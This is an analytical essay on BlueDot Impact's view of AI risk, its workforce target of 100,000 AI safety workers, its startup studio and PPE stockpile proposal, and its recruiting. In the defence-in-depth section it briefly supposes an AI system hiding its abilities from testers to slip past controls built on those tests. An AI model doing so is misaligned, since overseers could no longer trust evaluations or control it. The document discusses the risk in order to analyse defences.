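BlueDot's leaders have worried about much the same dangers since 2023: people misusing AI, people losing control of it, and a few companies or governments using it to gain too much power. They think the main obstacle to reducing these risks is that too few people work on them. In late 2025 BlueDot said the world needed 100,000 full-time AI safety workers by 2030, about 50 times its estimate of the number at the time. Courses alone are very unlikely to produce that many, and the field may not have the jobs, money or managers for them.

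Most of the detail on AI risk comes from Jamie Bernardi, Li-Lian Ang and unsigned posts on BlueDot's blog. Dewi Erwan's public statements are mostly about who should join the field and how to help them enter it.

### The risks

In his autumn 2023 article for St John's College, Bernardi listed the problems that worried AI practitioners: malicious use of advanced systems, AI with values that differ from people's, and loss of control over a powerful "rogue AI". He also warned that regulation, one of the remedies, could help to keep capital in the hands of the very few companies and governments that develop and deploy advanced AI first.

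At GovAI a few months later, he worked on what society could do once a risky technology had already spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling which systems get built, and who gets them, becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Such controls also block good uses as well as bad ones. They therefore recommend adaptation as well, meaning anything that reduces the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. For example, better checks on who can order synthetic DNA would reduce the danger from a model that can help design viruses, without changing the model.

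BlueDot came to a similar view in 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In an unsigned post the following year, BlueDot wrote that o3's results had surprised even experts, and that its own courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming. Staff asked more than 50 people in AI safety how soon AI could pose major risks, how costly it would be to control, how quickly bad actors would get the most advanced capabilities, whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before they acted.

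The experts recommended very different strategies, depending on what they feared most. Those particularly worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control over the training and deployment of AI. Others were mainly worried about concentrated power, and their suggestions went as far as fully decentralised training, with society building resilience to the consequences. BlueDot didn't report how many people held each view.

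BlueDot didn't choose a side either. It adopted "defence in depth", the principle behind the containment vessels and backup cooling systems of nuclear reactors: build several independent layers of protection, because any one of them may fail. It proposed five layers for AI:

| Layer | Aim | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent | Stop rogue, hostile or unsafe actors from training dangerous models | Controls on computing power, treaties |
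| Detect | Find out what models can do before they cause harm | Capability tests, interpretability |
| Constrain | Keep dangerous models under control | Alignment, defences against jailbreaks |
| Withstand | Make society harder to damage | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response |
| Adapt | Manage the wider changes AI brings | Economic reform, new forms of governance |

The layers give much more protection if they fail independently. If each of the five lets through one threat in five, and their failures are independent, only about one threat in 3,000 gets past them all. But an AI system that can hide its abilities from testers may also get past controls that rely on those tests, in which case the two layers give little more protection than one.

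The layers can also work against each other. BlueDot acknowledged that people would disagree fiercely about which models count as dangerous, and said the debate should be about how thick to make each layer. That doesn't really address some experts' fear of concentrated power. Controls on chips and training might stop a terrorist group, but they would also give governments more say over who has advanced AI, so a thicker first layer could worsen what these experts see as the main danger.

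Ang, then BlueDot's product manager, described the dangers more concretely on Into AI Safety in September 2025. Ang discussed three that BlueDot was planning around: weaker human oversight in high-risk situations, such as wars that AI speeds up; catastrophic terrorism, for example with bioweapons; and the concentration of wealth and power, for example in surveillance states.

A month later, in *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*, Ang (2025) wrote about cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and water systems. Ang argued that AI can automate much of an attack, including the search for weak points, so less skilled attackers can do more damage in less time. Defenders also have AI, so the main question is whether it helps them as much as it helps attackers, and Ang thought attackers were pulling ahead.

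By April 2026 the list had grown to include job loss and disempowerment. Ang discussed both on *Defense in Depth*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Ang also discussed pandemics, cyberattacks and the risk that power could become concentrated in companies or in the AI systems themselves.

BlueDot now teaches nearly the same list. Its *AGI Strategy* course outline has four "pathways to harm": power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles in the economy and government.

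This is a large change from 2021, when the early weeks of Richard Ngo's curriculum were about why an AGI might pursue goals its makers did not intend. Concentrated power, pandemics and infrastructure attacks could all come from AI that does exactly what its user wants. BlueDot still addresses unintended goals in the "constrain" layer and in its technical course. The change is probably partly due to the audience, since BlueDot designed AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, while Ngo's course mostly trained future researchers.

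### The case that people are the bottleneck

Erwan compared AI safety in 2021 to physics without any degree courses, because interested people had no good way to learn the subject. His later argument is broader. In November 2022 he discussed "talent gaps" across effective altruism on Hear This Idea. By mid-2025 BlueDot was calling for "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers", including treaty negotiators, chip security experts, crisis responders, economists and philosophers. In a more recent recruitment text on Impactpool, BlueDot called the gap between the speed of AI progress and the growth of this workforce "the most dangerous mismatch of our time".

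Erwan's fullest statement of the argument is probably a podcast interview lasting 2 hours and 39 minutes, which BlueDot promotes as "Our CEO's story". BlueDot says it covers how the organization started, why talent is the bottleneck for AI safety, and what it is like to work there, but doesn't give the date or the name of the show. It is probably newer than the 2022 *Hear This Idea* episode, which is about as long. That episode covered talent gaps in effective altruism, not AI safety in particular, and BlueDot was three months old, so Erwan would have had little to say about working there.

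In its post "What we're building", BlueDot sums up its current strategy as making sure that the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity have "capable owners". This emphasis differs from the 100,000-worker target. A few hundred very good leaders could own all of these problems, though they would presumably need many others to help solve them.

In an unsigned post from about November 2025, BlueDot Impact wrote that roughly 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and that the number had to reach 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios". It didn't explain how it arrived at that target.

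The starting figure is also uncertain. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that between 1,100 and a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI, and notes that the World Health Organization employs more than 8,000. The comparison is a reasonable argument that the field is small for the size of the problem, but it doesn't show that the right size is 100,000.

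To grow 50-fold in five years, the field would have to multiply by about 2.2 every year. Longterm Wiki puts growth since 2020 at 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for others. The table compares the target with growth at 30% a year.

| End of year | Workers needed to stay on course | Workers at 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2026 | 4,400 | 2,600 |
| 2027 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
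| 2028 | 20,900 | 4,400 |
| 2029 | 45,700 | 5,700 |
| 2030 | 100,000 | 7,400 |

At 30% growth a year, the field would reach 100,000 workers in about 15 years, around 2040. Even on the faster path, more than half of the new workers would have to join in 2030 alone.

If one course graduate in four took a full-time AI safety job, a rate chosen only for illustration, the field would need about 390,000 graduates to gain 98,000 workers. That is 39 times as many people as BlueDot has trained so far. The real rate is probably lower. Only 20 of the 342 people offered places in early 2022 joined the field after expressing no interest in it. At that rate, bringing in 98,000 people who weren't already planning to join would take about 1.7 million places.

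BlueDot never said it would train all these people itself. In a 2025 job advert, it set goals for 2027 of training about 100,000 people a year and placing more than 4,000 in AI safety work. The 100,000 are people taking Future of AI, a two-hour introduction, so that figure is unrelated to the similar workforce target and is a poor guide to how many would change careers. The 4,000 placements would supply about 4% of the extra workers.

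The target is easier to reach if "AI safety" covers everyone in the five layers. Many cybersecurity specialists and public health officials already do related work, and some could move to AI risks without leaving their employers. But then 2,000 is probably an undercount of the people working on AI safety today, and the field doesn't need to grow 50-fold.

### The startup studio

BlueDot published the 100,000 figure to explain why it was trying a "startup studio" alongside its courses. Its AGI Strategy course had already attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier companies. The course and the incubator weeks worked well for people who arrived with expertise and an idea. With the studio, BlueDot wanted to choose the problem first and then find someone to solve it.

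Before recruiting anyone, BlueDot's staff would study a problem in depth and work out what needed doing, who might pay for it and who could lead it. They would then look for serial entrepreneurs with relevant experience, on the theory that past success is the best predictor of future success. They would pitch to each one personally, explaining the threat, why the person's skills fitted, which experts could help and where the money might come from. BlueDot also wanted generalists to join as co-founders or early employees, and specialists to advise them.

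The first problem was personal protective equipment (PPE) for pandemics. Staff spent three weeks on it and interviewed more than 50 experts, separately from the strategy interviews.

They imagined an attacker releasing ten pathogens at once, each about as contagious as COVID-19 and each killing 20% of the people it infected. In this scenario, governments order everyone to stay at home. The lockdown works only while homes still get food, water and power, so the people who supply them have to keep going to work. If those workers think they will catch the disease and kill their families, they will stay at home too. Everyone else then has to go out to find food, and the lockdown collapses.

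BlueDot thought existing stockpiles were far too small to prevent this. The United States had enough N95 masks (disposable masks that filter out most airborne particles) to protect healthcare workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpiles for workers in other critical industries. BlueDot estimated that 30% or more of the population would die if the attack happened now, though it put a question mark on the estimate. Each pathogen kills a fifth of those it infects, so the estimate assumes that many people catch more than one, or that many die from shortages.

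BlueDot proposed a large stockpile of elastomeric half-mask respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. They protect better than N95s, and BlueDot thought they would also cost less over a long pandemic because each filter lasts 6 to 12 months. It estimated that stockpiles for North America would cost between $1 billion and $20 billion. Governments could buy the masks for their reserves, or philanthropists could pay for them. BlueDot also suggested a company that would sell a kind of pandemic insurance to critical industries, with investors paying for the stockpile. It knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time.

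The argument is probably weakest about workers. Many of them went to work during COVID-19, but that disease killed a far smaller share of the people it infected, so nobody knows how they would behave in BlueDot's scenario. The twentyfold range in the cost estimate also suggests BlueDot was far from having a business plan.

BlueDot promised to publish a fuller analysis next, but it doesn't seem to have announced a PPE company, a stockpile or a funder for either. PPE was still part of its biosecurity course in May 2026, when the course outline, *Biosecurity*, listed "Pandemic-proof PPE" as one of two options in a 90-minute unit on blocking transmission.

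BlueDot Impact also said, in an advert for a head of operations, that it would launch an entrepreneurs-in-residence programme for 10 to 20 people at a time. No programme of that name appears among those it now runs.

The simpler approach of backing people with their own ideas has produced at least one company, Exona. Its founders, Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz, were quantitative analysts at Bank of America before they went through BlueDot's incubator. In January 2026, they told Erwan on BlueDot Impact's *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?* that insurance could make AI safer faster than regulation could, and cited steam boiler insurance as a historical parallel. Their expertise in pricing risk seems to have mattered more than any record of founding companies, which is weak evidence, from one company, against the studio's focus on serial entrepreneurs.

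### Whom Erwan wants to recruit

As a mentor at MATS, Erwan accepts people from a wide range of backgrounds and doesn't ask for a technical degree or previous work in AI safety. He asks for hard work, very good communication and "a burning desire to make AI go well", and says he works best with people who are "intense" and mission-driven.

Fellows who want to start a company begin by thinking through possible futures and threats. They choose one threat, compare ways of reducing it, and look for the approach that best fits their skills. By the end they should have a first strategy they can use to recruit a team and raise money. The method resembles the startup studio's, except that the founder chooses the problem. Fellows who prefer field-building might run workshops for policymakers or help grow a small field such as gradual disempowerment.

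Some of the groups Erwan suggests recruiting, such as maths olympiad winners and elite military units, are very exclusive. Ang's September 2025 interview covered elitism, exclusion and echo chambers as common problems in AI safety, and how BlueDot tries to reduce them. BlueDot can still keep its courses open to almost anyone while Erwan looks for exceptional people. But a field that gets its leaders from a few elite groups could easily become more insular, even if those groups are new to it.

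### Are trained newcomers what the field lacks?

The main objection to BlueDot's case is that the field already has plenty of trained newcomers and is short of jobs, hiring capacity and experienced managers. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes AI safety as badly short of talent, but also reports "countless stories" of mid-career professionals struggling to enter the field. Both can be true if employers need skills that most applicants don't have, or if nobody has time to hire and supervise new people.

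BlueDot partly agrees. In 2026 it advertised an online event, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, by claiming that the biggest shortage was of program managers, operators, chiefs of staff, field-builders and founders. It said that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract only a few. If so, another course for would-be researchers would mostly increase competition for research jobs.

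Employers need different skills within research teams too. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2026 that his team's bottleneck used to be working out the ideal approach, but was now getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. That takes engineering skill and patience with colleagues, which are hard to teach in a 25-hour course.

Erwan has featured this view in interviews for BlueDot Impact. In December 2025, he interviewed David Conrad, who ran a chain of pet resorts before moving into AI policy, for *AI Safety Needs More Generalists*. A month later, he interviewed Ryan Kidd of MATS for *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. Kidd thinks the field badly needs "amplifiers", people who can connect technical work with operations and strategy. These are the guests' opinions, but Erwan's choice of guests fits the kind of people he recruits.

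BlueDot has responded by trying to find out what employers lack and helping to create new jobs. In a 2025 advert, it sought someone to ask hiring managers which people they needed, and funders which projects they would support if the talent were available. Its grants and incubator also help people start organisations that may later hire others. BlueDot is also working on the shortage of grantmakers. In *What’s wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (July 2026) mentioned developing a BlueDot course for AI safety grantmakers.

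BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* gives newcomers similar advice, recommending that they start from a problem they want to solve, not from the jobs that are open. This makes sense for a confident founder with savings or a grant, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a salary and a manager, as most people do early in a career.

New organisations still need long-term funding. At an illustrative average of $100,000 each, 100,000 workers would cost $10 billion a year. Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110–130 million, enough for about 1,200 people at that rate. Philanthropy has probably grown since, but companies and governments would have to pay for most of the jobs. BlueDot's own history doesn't show how to fund this work without philanthropy, because, according to its 2025 job advert, everything it had raised by then came from Open Philanthropy.

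Managers would be even harder to find at the speed BlueDot wants. If the field grew 2.2-fold every year and nobody left, more than half of its workers at any time would have less than a year's experience. Every ten people who had been there longer would have to train about 12 newcomers a year while doing their own jobs. Recruiting experienced founders and managers from other industries would help, and this is the best argument for the startup studio, even though its first attempt doesn't seem to have produced a company.
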